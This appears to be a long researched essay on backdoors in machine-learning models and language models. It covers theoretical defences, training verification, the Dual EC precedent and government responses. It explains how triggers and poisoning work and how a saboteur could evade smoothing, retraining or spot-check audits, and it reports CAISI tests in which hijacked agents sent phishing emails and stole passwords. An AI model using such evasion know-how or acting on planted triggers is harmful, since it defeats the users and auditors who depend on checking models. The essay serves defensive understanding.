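In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a theory of removing backdoors without detecting them. Their example is a tax office that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier could give the model a secret list of people whose returns always pass, or sell tax evaders small changes that get their returns past it, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". The theory covers both, because it counts any malicious choice among accurate models as a backdoor.

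Goldwasser and colleagues call the defence a mitigator. Given any sufficiently accurate model from the supplier, the mitigator must produce essentially the same output as a clean model that the defender would have been happy to use. That output can be wrong on some inputs, as even an honest model's would be. The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest number of random examples, but has to assume that the right answers follow a certain kind of pattern. They regard this assumption as reasonable because the supplier controls the model but not the world it describes.

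### From whole numbers to real data

The subtraction trick relies on numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, but real measurements usually have a limited range. If x is a large income and r is another, x + r may be larger than any income the model was built for. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on such a sum. Even when the sum stays within range, its distribution depends on x, so a saboteur could corrupt the inputs the defender is likely to ask about.

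Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points that lie on a straight line with x. A linear function changes at a steady rate along a line, so the defender can calculate its value at x from the model's answers at the two points. Each point, taken separately, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of inputs. Picking points evenly along the line would not achieve this, because high-dimensional shapes have almost all their volume near the surface. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one point in a million (1/2^20) lies within half a radius of the centre. If x is at the centre, picking evenly along the line would put half the points in that small region, which a saboteur could corrupt with almost no loss of accuracy.

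The correct method therefore tends to pick points far from x, which magnifies small errors in the model's answers. To get an answer within δ of the truth for a function of n variables, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. If the model uses 100 variables to predict a sum of money and the defender wants an answer within $1,000 of the truth, the model has to be accurate to within 50 cents on nearly all inputs.

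That is a *local* mitigator, which corrects one answer at a time. A *global* mitigator produces a whole clean model. The paper's global mitigator works when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the right answers form a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of simpler ones, each of which depends only on whether the number of yeses in some group of inputs is odd or even. In a Fourier-heavy function, every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ. An accurate model must give substantial weight to the same groups, whatever else the saboteur has done. The defender can therefore query the suspect model only to find which groups matter, then measure the weights again using their own correctly labelled examples.

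| Method | What the right answers must look like | How good the suspect model must be | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, linear | Close to a linear function | Within δ/20n on nearly all inputs | One answer to within δ, with no labelled examples |
| Local, linear with harmless noise | A linear function plus random errors that no adversary controls | Within roughly δ/n^0.9 on nearly all inputs | One answer to within δ, with no systematic bias, using some labelled examples |
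| Local, polynomial of degree d | Close to such a polynomial | Within roughly δ/(nd²)^d, except on fewer than one input in 20d | One answer to within δ, with no labelled examples |
| Global | Close to a Fourier-heavy function of yes-or-no inputs | Average squared error of at most roughly τ² | A whole clean model, using some labelled examples |

All four methods also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their range. The local methods also need this range to be bounded and convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. Loan applications and tax returns are far from meeting these conditions. The accuracy requirements are severe. For a cubic function of 100 inputs, (nd²)^d is 729 million, so the model would have to be almost perfect on most inputs.

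A mitigator is useful only if it takes less data or computation than training a new model, and here the results are more encouraging. Learning a linear function from scratch takes about n labelled examples, while the basic local method takes none, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model doesn't grow with n. The advantage can be larger for the global method. For example, the known method for learning decision trees from random examples takes time on the order of n^(log n) when the trees check at most log₂ n variables before giving an answer. With 1,024 variables, that means at most ten checks per answer and about 2^100 steps to learn the tree. If the global method can query a suspect model that is wrong on no more than about one input in n², or one in a million here, the time grows only as a fixed power of n.

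Goldwasser and colleagues describe these results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real models, which seems fair. The theorems show that a backdoor nobody can find may still be removable, but they cover only functions far simpler than the ones people need neural networks for.

### Blurring the input

An earlier defence, in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, requires much less of the true function. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy version, and averages the answers. If a trigger changes the input only slightly, the noisy versions of the original and altered inputs overlap almost completely, so the average answers are nearly the same.

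For a model whose answers lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues proved two bounds:

change in the averaged answer ≤ 3.84 × (size of the alteration) / σ

extra error ≤ 2Lσ√d

Here σ is the amount of noise, d is the number of inputs, and L limits how quickly the right answer can change as the inputs change. The first bound holds for any model, however it was sabotaged, and needs no assumption about the true function. The second needs one, but the user can measure the averaged model's accuracy instead. Averaging also takes fairly few runs, since about 1,060 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, whatever the model's size.

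Adding more noise increases protection but reduces accuracy, and the guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. In the paper's example, the defence at most triples an error of ε and protects against alterations of up to εd^(1/4)/15.4, where d is the number of inputs. With a million inputs and ε = 0.1, that distance is about 0.2, whereas changing a single input from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1. The trade-off may be better in practice than the proof guarantees, though. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen and others which suggest that several ordinary networks stay accurate after this kind of smoothing.

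The more basic problem is that the user must know roughly how large the saboteur's alterations are. A saboteur who knows σ can plan larger alterations. The saboteur can also protect the signature backdoor with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the signature to survive the noise.

Adding noise to a return doesn't help against a secret list of favoured taxpayers. The supplier can make the model give the wrong answer for a favoured person's return and for every return that closely resembles it, so all the noisy versions get the same wrong answer. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes because so few real returns fall in that region. Self-correction avoids this by querying the model on inputs from across the whole range. The supplier can't corrupt the answers to many of those inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

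### Backdoors that further training leaves alone

Many users train a downloaded model a little more on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network of the type they consider has an equivalent, roughly three times as large and one layer deeper, that ordinary training can't change at all.

The equivalent network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight separately would affect the error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so the error stays the same and no weight moves.

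This is a rather clumsy way to hide a backdoor, because a user would soon notice that their training had no effect, and anyone who looked at the weights would see three identical copies. The signature backdoor is more worrying because it often persists through training without any special construction. The signature checker gives the same output on every input the user can supply, so small changes to its weights typically don't affect the error. Training can therefore leave the checker unchanged while the rest of the network keeps learning normally.

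Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training. Retraining every layer may well damage them, but the user would have no way to check whether it had.

### What can a user of a language model replace?

A reverse firewall works because it is known mathematically exactly which ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, so the firewall can swap one for another without decrypting either. Something similar is sometimes possible for models with simple inputs. The bank could randomize the last digits of every requested sum before passing it to its classifier, and the tax office could write every address in a standard form. Either step would destroy a signature hidden in those details.

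The saboteur could hide the signature elsewhere in the input, but each detail the bank removes leaves less room for it. If only 20 bits of meaningless detail remain in an application, it has about a million variants, and the bank can run the model on all of them to see whether the decision ever changes.

A prompt to a language model has far more room, because people can word the same request in many ways. The nearest equivalent of re-randomising a prompt would be to have a second, trusted model reword it before the suspect model receives it. This should work best against the triggers that are hardest to find. A digital signature encoded in the choice of words stops working if a few of the words change, unless the saboteur has added an error-correcting code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger learned from poisoned examples is often enough to set off the backdoor, so these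 triggers are more likely to survive rewording.

Rewording can't remove a trigger that is part of the prompt's meaning. If a model writes worse code when the customer is a US defence contractor, a faithful paraphrase will still mention the contractor. Names, figures and program code often have to stay unchanged, so a trigger in them can also survive. And no rule defines when two prompts are equivalent, so the rewording model will sometimes change the request by mistake, which a cryptographic firewall never does.

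Rewording the model's answers could destroy a secret hidden in the choice of words, as a firewall does with secrets hidden in ciphertexts. But a saboteur usually wants to influence what the answer says, and rewording a flawed program or bad advice leaves it just as harmful.

The weights contain some replaceable choices too. A user can shuffle the neurons within a layer and adjust the connections to match, and the network will still compute the same function. That would erase a message hidden in the order of the neurons, but it would not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the function.

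Self-correction carries over even less well, because it needs a known equation that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. Arithmetic has such equations, but nobody can work out the right code for a login page by combining a model's answers to random requests.

Published attempts to disable backdoors in language models without finding the trigger have therefore relied on experiment instead of proof. Harabor and colleagues tested steering and found no general adjustment that worked, while some kinds of specialised training have had partial success. Haselhorst and colleagues came closer to replacing the suspect model. They trained a clean model to imitate it so that they could look for differences, but a user could also run the clean model instead. The user would need a clean model of about the same size and design to start from, and many people download an untrusted model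 because they have nothing comparable that they trust.

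## Can a developer prove that weights were trained honestly?

People who download a model can't fully audit it or reliably clean it, so the remaining option is to check how the developer trained it. Cryptographers can prove that someone carried out a given computation correctly. But a model with the Random Fourier Features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would pass this check, because the saboteur tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

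### Who picks the random numbers?

Goldwasser and colleagues see three ways to close this gap. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove it sampled them fairly, or several servers can generate them jointly.

A client like the bank can easily supply them by sending a short seed. An open-weight model has no such client, because most of its users arrive after training has finished.

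It is hard to prove that random numbers were sampled fairly, because rigged numbers can look exactly like fair ones. But the trainer can show that they had almost no choice of numbers, for example by deriving the seed from a nothing-up-my-sleeve number. Even a freely chosen seed helps if it is short. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2^64 sets of starting weights, and it is extremely unlikely that any of them contains a pattern the saboteur has the key to, unless the saboteur also designed the random number generator.

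Outsiders can sometimes check such a seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* rebuilt the training of some models released by the research institute Ai2. The released files didn't include the settings, so the paper recovered them from Ai2's scripts. It then checked the starting weights against the seed before training began. Every other seed it tried matched only the weights that start at one whatever the seed.

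Joint generation uses coin-flipping, a method from 1981. Suppose three servers want a random number from 0 to 999. Each picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all three commitments are public, the servers reveal their numbers, and the last three digits of the sum are the result. If two dishonest servers picked 412 and 77 and an honest one picked 830, the sum is 1,319 and the result is 319. The dishonest servers had to commit before the 830 was revealed, so they couldn't steer the result. The last server to reveal can still withhold its number if the total is unfavorable, but that only gives it another try.

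### When the trainer is also the expert

Goldwasser and colleagues name two drawbacks of verified training. The first is that the trainer has to do considerably more work than training alone would take, though they hope better methods will reduce this. The second, which they consider more serious, is that verification works when the client specifies the training procedure and the trainer only supplies computers, but is much harder when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise. They leave that case open.

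Somebody still has to decide what honest training would have been. If Snoogle chooses the data, it can include poisoned examples and then truthfully prove that it trained on exactly that data. If it chooses the architecture, it can build the fault into that. The bank hired Snoogle because the bank couldn't make these choices itself, so it would struggle to judge them.

Publishers of open-weight models almost always supply the expertise. Verification can still help their users, because people can then look for sabotage in the data and code instead of in the weights, which nobody can read. They may miss the sabotage, though, since about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

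### Signatures on model files

The tool that requires the least computation is an ordinary digital signature on the model's files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a program that makes and checks these signatures. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it handles models of any format and size. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists times of one second to sign an 8-kilobyte file and 0.6 seconds to verify it. Large models take longer because the program has to read every byte, but the time is still trivial compared with training.

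The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has adopted the same standard.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose a fake OpenAI release like the one in 2026 if users checked that the signature was OpenAI's. Accepting any valid signature gives little protection, because an impostor can sign too. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected signer's identity as an input.

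The signature gives no information about what the signer put in the file. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can unknowingly sign a model that an intruder has altered. Juniper shipped the intruder's Q in its official releases for more than three years, and signatures on those releases would have been valid.

### Models that lose their history

A signature also stops matching once someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. The new publisher can sign the new version, but users can't learn from that signature where the weights came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them.

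One remedy is a bill of materials, a list of what went into a model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, suggests that it could include the base model, major datasets, any models that generated training data or graded answers, and anyone who can still update the system. Keeping such a list takes little effort at any size, and some regulations already require parts of it. But it contains only what the publisher chooses to declare. A saboteur would leave out the poisoned data, and an honest publisher can't list poisoned data it doesn't know about.

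The study looked at NVIDIA's Nemotron models, many of which NVIDIA built from other companies' weights. According to its documentation, AceReason-Nemotron-7B came from a DeepSeek model that was itself based on Alibaba's Qwen, but neither appears in its name. In one list of 46 Nemotron models, only one of the 27 built from Qwen weights has "Qwen" in its name, while all nine built from Meta's Llama have "Llama" in theirs. NVIDIA discloses the ancestry, but a company that had banned Chinese models could easily approve one of the 27 without realising.

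Chang and colleagues tested whether the ancestry can still be detected from the models themselves. Cisco's method compares weights, while VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Where the Nemotron weights came from | Qwen share of nearest neighbours, Cisco (184 models) | Qwen share of nearest neighbours, VAIL (1,159 models) |
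|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the groups in the right order, which would be very unlikely by chance. But these shares can't establish the history of any one model. By Cisco's method, the shares for individual models ranged from 7% to 33% in both the Qwen and NVIDIA groups. Models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same data or the same teacher model. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate rather than proof of descent.

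A model's lineage matters because backdoors can survive further training. If someone finds a backdoor in a base model, every company running a descendant needs to know, and a list of publishers doesn't show which models are descendants. A descendant may not have kept the backdoor, so each company would still have to test its own copy.

### Training that anyone can repeat

A developer can publish the data, code and seed so that others can repeat the training and compare the weights. Ordinary training doesn't allow this comparison, because rounding depends on the order in which processors add numbers, and that order can change between runs. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

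Developers can fix the order. *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to do this for one part of training, describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes making all computation, communication and data flow repeatable for a 560-billion-parameter model, mainly to catch programming errors. Training can therefore be repeatable at very large scale, but usually only on the developer's own type of hardware, so an outsider with different processors may get different weights.

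Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed that limit for a model with 1.61 billion parameters. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips and on ordinary processors. The software fixes the order of every sum and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Gensyn released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool that lets anyone replay a step and compare the result with a published hash.

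Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors. Donaghy and colleagues report that repeatable training takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training. That figure excludes the time spent hashing the model at every step, which the real run included. With hashing, their measurements imply that training takes nearly seven times as long. Partly because of this slowdown, they trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks.

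Auditors have to check every step, because a single false one is enough to insert a backdoor. For example, a developer could train honestly until the last step, then substitute backdoored weights and publish their hash. The published speeds imply a run of roughly 86,000 steps, so an auditor who replayed 1,000 at random would have about a 1.2% chance of catching the substitution. Replaying one step takes around 15 minutes on a processor like those Gensyn used, and replaying them all takes as much computing as the original run.

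Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. If the volunteers picked steps at random, it would take about a million replays before they had probably covered them all, so assigning the steps would be far better.

A complete audit would rule out undisclosed data, rigged randomness and later edits to the weights, which is more than any other released language model offers. It would not show that the disclosed data are harmless, as Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe the software that makes the results repeatable as proprietary, so auditors who can't inspect it have to trust Gensyn's own software when they check its model.

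### Sealed logs and spot checks

Replaying every training step is too expensive for a client who has paid someone else to fine-tune a model. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider logs each step and saves regular checkpoints. When training ends, the provider seals the log by publishing hashes of it. The auditor then chooses steps at random, replays them from the nearest checkpoint and compares the results with the log. The provider can't tailor the log to the audit because it seals the log before learning which steps the auditor will check.

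In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues ran 100 training steps with three deliberate faults. The auditor picked ten steps at random, including one of the faulty ones. The logged size of the weight change at that step was zero, but replaying the step gave 0.085, so the provider failed the audit. The training took about six minutes and the audit less than two and a half. Making the training repeatable and logging it slowed it by 13% to 50% at this size. In separate tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

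Spot checks work much better against skipped work than against sabotage, because a provider who skips work to save money has to skip many steps, while a saboteur may need to falsify only one. If the auditor picks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 41% when ten are bad but only 5% when one is. Replaying from a checkpoint also covers some neighbouring steps, which improves the odds a little.

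Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by more often checking steps that had unusual log entries. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had used the wrong learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the provider had skipped updates, which didn't stand out. A careful saboteur would make their log entries look ordinary too. The method also deliberately doesn't cover harmful data that the provider declared in advance and trained on as agreed.

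### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay requires access to the training data, which most developers won't give. A developer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they computed an update correctly, without revealing the data or the weights. They first publish commitments to both, then prove that the committed data and the old weights produce the new weights.

Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying A and B, two tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, gives C. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems for neural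 networks use related random checks, together with cryptography that hides the numbers.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving the training of LoRA adapters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review by the team behind ReplayAudit, each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia, Xu and Wang found no model size given for those figures.

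Training a whole model is harder to prove, because every weight changes and the run is much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take about 2.4 years, even for a network less than a hundredth of Open-1B's size.

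Liang and colleagues propose a faster proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. They estimate from timings of the main components that this would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover training. But a backdoored model would pass, just as Snoogle's classifier passed the bank's accuracy test. Users of an open-weight model don't need this proof, since they can run the test themselves.

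Even when a proof does cover the training, secrecy also limits what it can establish. It can show that the weights came from the committed data, but outsiders can't inspect the data for poison. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a partial solution called ZkAudit. After the developer commits to the data and weights and proves the training, auditors can ask questions about the data and weights and get answers with proofs that they are correct. For example, an auditor could ask whether the data contain a particular phrase, but would have to know which phrase to ask about.

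Trusted hardware is faster. A sealed part of a chip runs the training and signs a record of what it ran. But users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Young and Yung showed that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor in a sealed device.

The table compares the tools by the largest model and the cost reported in 2025 and 2026.

| Tool | What it establishes | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
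| Signature | Who released the file, and that it is unchanged | Any size | About a second for a small file |
| Bill of materials | What the publisher declares | Any size | Record-keeping |
| Repeatable training, open to audit (Donaghy and colleagues) | That the published data, code and seed produced the weights, if auditors replay every step | 1.61 billion parameters | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the audit |
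| Sealed logs with replay (Xia and colleagues) | That the sampled fine-tuning steps match the log | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion, plus the audit |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | That the committed data produced the updates | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | How the committed weights score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test |

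### A backdoor as proof of authorship

A signature is also weak evidence of who trained a model, because anyone can copy the weights and sign them with their own key. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the mathematics behind their statistically undetectable backdoor lets a developer build stronger evidence into the weights.

The developer proves authorship with the backdoor key, a list of whole numbers z. Anyone can check it by running the network on z and on a list of zeros and seeing whether the two outputs are almost identical. The developer's z always passes, and under the same assumptions about lattice problems as before, nobody else can feasibly find a list that does. If the first layer compresses its input strongly enough, the mark barely affects how the network works.

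The check needs only two queries, so it would work on a copy that someone runs behind a website. It should also work on many derivatives, because the collision arises in the first layer, which training never changes. Retraining the later layers wouldn't remove the collision as long as they still roughly preserve distances. Someone who replaced the first layer could erase the mark, but they would probably have to retrain the rest of the network to suit the new one.

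This works only for the networks that the backdoor theorem covers, which don't include current language models. The developer would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know z without revealing it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect this to be practical because the statement to prove is so simple.

Such a proof shows who chose the random numbers in the first layer, but not that they trained the rest honestly. It also proves that they hold a working backdoor. A client who supplies the random numbers therefore prevents both the backdoor and this proof of authorship.

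## How did governments and standards bodies respond?

No tool for checking training can yet show that a large language model has not been sabotaged, so officials have to make rules about released weights without knowing whether anyone has tampered with them. NIST faced much the same problem in September 2013, when it had no proof that anyone held the secret number behind Dual EC but had to decide whether to keep the standard.

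### Why NIST gave up Dual EC

NIST first issued a bulletin strongly recommending against using the Dual EC generator, and reopened the standard for public comment. The following April, it dropped the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence in the algorithm.

Between 2007 and 2014, NIST changed its view of who needed to prove their case, although the mathematics stayed the same. In 2007 it expected critics to show that someone held the key to the backdoor. By 2014 it was willing to drop the generator from its standard because people had good reason to distrust it. NIST gave up very little by doing so, since the same document specified three other generators, all much faster.

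The decision didn't remove Dual EC from products that already contained it. Juniper was still shipping it more than two years after the bulletin.

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed five outsiders to review US surveillance. In December 2013 they recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards". They also recommended splitting off the part of the NSA that protects communications into a separate agency. Obama made no commitment on encryption standards in his speech on surveillance reform the next month, and in 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying arms.

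NIST's main outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reported in July 2014 that NIST had depended too much on the NSA's expertise. Seven experts helped the committee, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, who wrote in his own statement that Dual EC almost certainly contained a backdoor. The committee advised NIST to work more openly and to hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST did need more cryptographers, as John Kelsey's note about the limit of his competence had shown.

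In March 2016, after two public drafts, NIST finished new rules for developing cryptographic standards, NISTIR 7977. They commit NIST to principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit, and describe how it runs public comment periods and competitions. In the post-quantum encryption competition that NIST opened later that year, for example, teams from around the world submitted designs in public, and each had to explain where its constants came from, to help rule out backdoors. NIST had accepted the points in Dual EC without any such explanation. In 2023 it also approved elliptic curves designed outside the government for use in digital signatures, so users have an alternative to the ones the NSA supplied.

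The rules bind NIST but not the NSA, and a federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA when it develops security standards. NIST can record what the NSA contributes, but it can't make the NSA reveal a secret number. Some critics think NIST is still too secretive about its relationship with the NSA. In 2022 Daniel Bernstein sued to get records of the NSA's role in the post-quantum competition.

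In 2018 ISO rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the NSA. Nobody had found a backdoor in either, but several delegations from other countries no longer trusted the NSA.

Congress learned fairly little about Juniper. In January 2016 the House oversight committee asked 24 federal agencies whether they had used the compromised devices. In June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden and other members asked Juniper what its own investigation had found. Reuters reported in October 2020 that Juniper had told a researcher it added Dual EC to meet a "customer requirement", without naming the customer. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a report on the lessons of the affair, but it later said it couldn't find the document.

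### An instruction to look for backdoors

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to assess the risks of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". The plan instructs federal agencies and doesn't bind companies. It also directs agencies to encourage open-weight models, partly because many businesses and government bodies have sensitive data they can't send to a closed model's provider.

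CAISI still has this task, although NIST's web page now lists the centre as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The first, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models, and none of its key findings concerned backdoors. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The DeepSeek models also echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives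 as the US models.

Later reports focused on what the models can do. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, has sections on the model's general abilities, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but none on backdoors. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model, covers only how well the model can hack and whether its safeguards prevent hacking.

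CAISI does this work with national security agencies, so it may have looked for backdoors without publishing what it found. Backdoors may also be missing from its published tests because they are harder to test for. To test GLM-5.2 for hijacking, CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. To test for a backdoor in the same way, the testers would need to know its trigger.

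The hijacking tests are still relevant to sabotage because an attacker who can take over an agent with a public attack has little need for a backdoor. Results vary between Chinese developers. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but it was hijacked sooner than closed US models when CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks.

### Guidance and law

In April 2024 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. They recommend checking signatures and hashes on model files, inspecting imported models in an isolated environment before using them, and scanning them for malicious code. In May 2025 most of the same agencies published guidance on securing AI data, including its supply chain. They advise companies to record where data came from, and to ask the developer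 of any model they build on to assure them that its training data contained nothing known to be compromised.

All of this advice is voluntary. It is sound against criminals who upload fake models or tamper with files, and against some poisoning by outsiders. It doesn't protect against a publisher who gives a false assurance, or an honest publisher who doesn't know the model has been poisoned.

The EU has come closer to creating a legal duty. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data (data poisoning) or on the pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). Software that judges people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the article would cover the bank's loan classifier from the first section. But the duty falls mainly on the system's provider, which in that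 example is Snoogle, and the Act lets providers of such systems assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. Snoogle could truthfully show that it had protected its training data from intruders without mentioning the backdoor it had planted itself.

The article was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like the bank's.

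The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, even if they release their weights openly. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A summary can't reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions, but it could be useful later, because publishing a false one is illegal whether or not anyone can prove sabotage.

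Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in October that EU agencies were also evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. The article added that models run locally still need testing, access controls and oversight. Running a model on your own servers stops its developer from collecting your data, but a backdoor in the weights works just as well there, as long as the trigger can reach the model.

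### The House investigation

In November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry, the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on how American companies came to build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The inquiry centred on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

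The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The two committees think AI will be harder to handle, because people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

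They reached five findings. American companies use Chinese models widely, and much of this use is hard to track. The models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. Much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities taken from American models. China deliberately gives its models away to make other countries dependent on them. The risks are growing, and the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

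Only the last of these is about hidden behaviour, and it applies equally to models from any other country. The headline findings don't include the discovery of a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published, but much of their public case concerns other dangers. They cite a September 2026 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models by improperly training their own models on the answers. They also describe recent break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from their own systems would not have made the banks any safer.

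The committees make 12 recommendations. According to Smalley, they want the government to support American open-weight models, set a standard for where models may come from, create an AI bill of materials and test Chinese models systematically. They would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

These proposals have no legal force on their own. Some of the ideas date back to at least April 2025, when Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* reported that the Select Committee had suggested stopping federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models. A milder bill was already moving through Congress in September 2026, and it would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in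 open-source AI race* (2026).

### Judging a model by where it came from

The case for judging a model by its origin is stronger when auditors can detect less. If no test can rule out sabotage, an official can still ask who made the model and who could have forced them to tamper with it. ISO's delegates reasoned in roughly this way about Simon and Speck.

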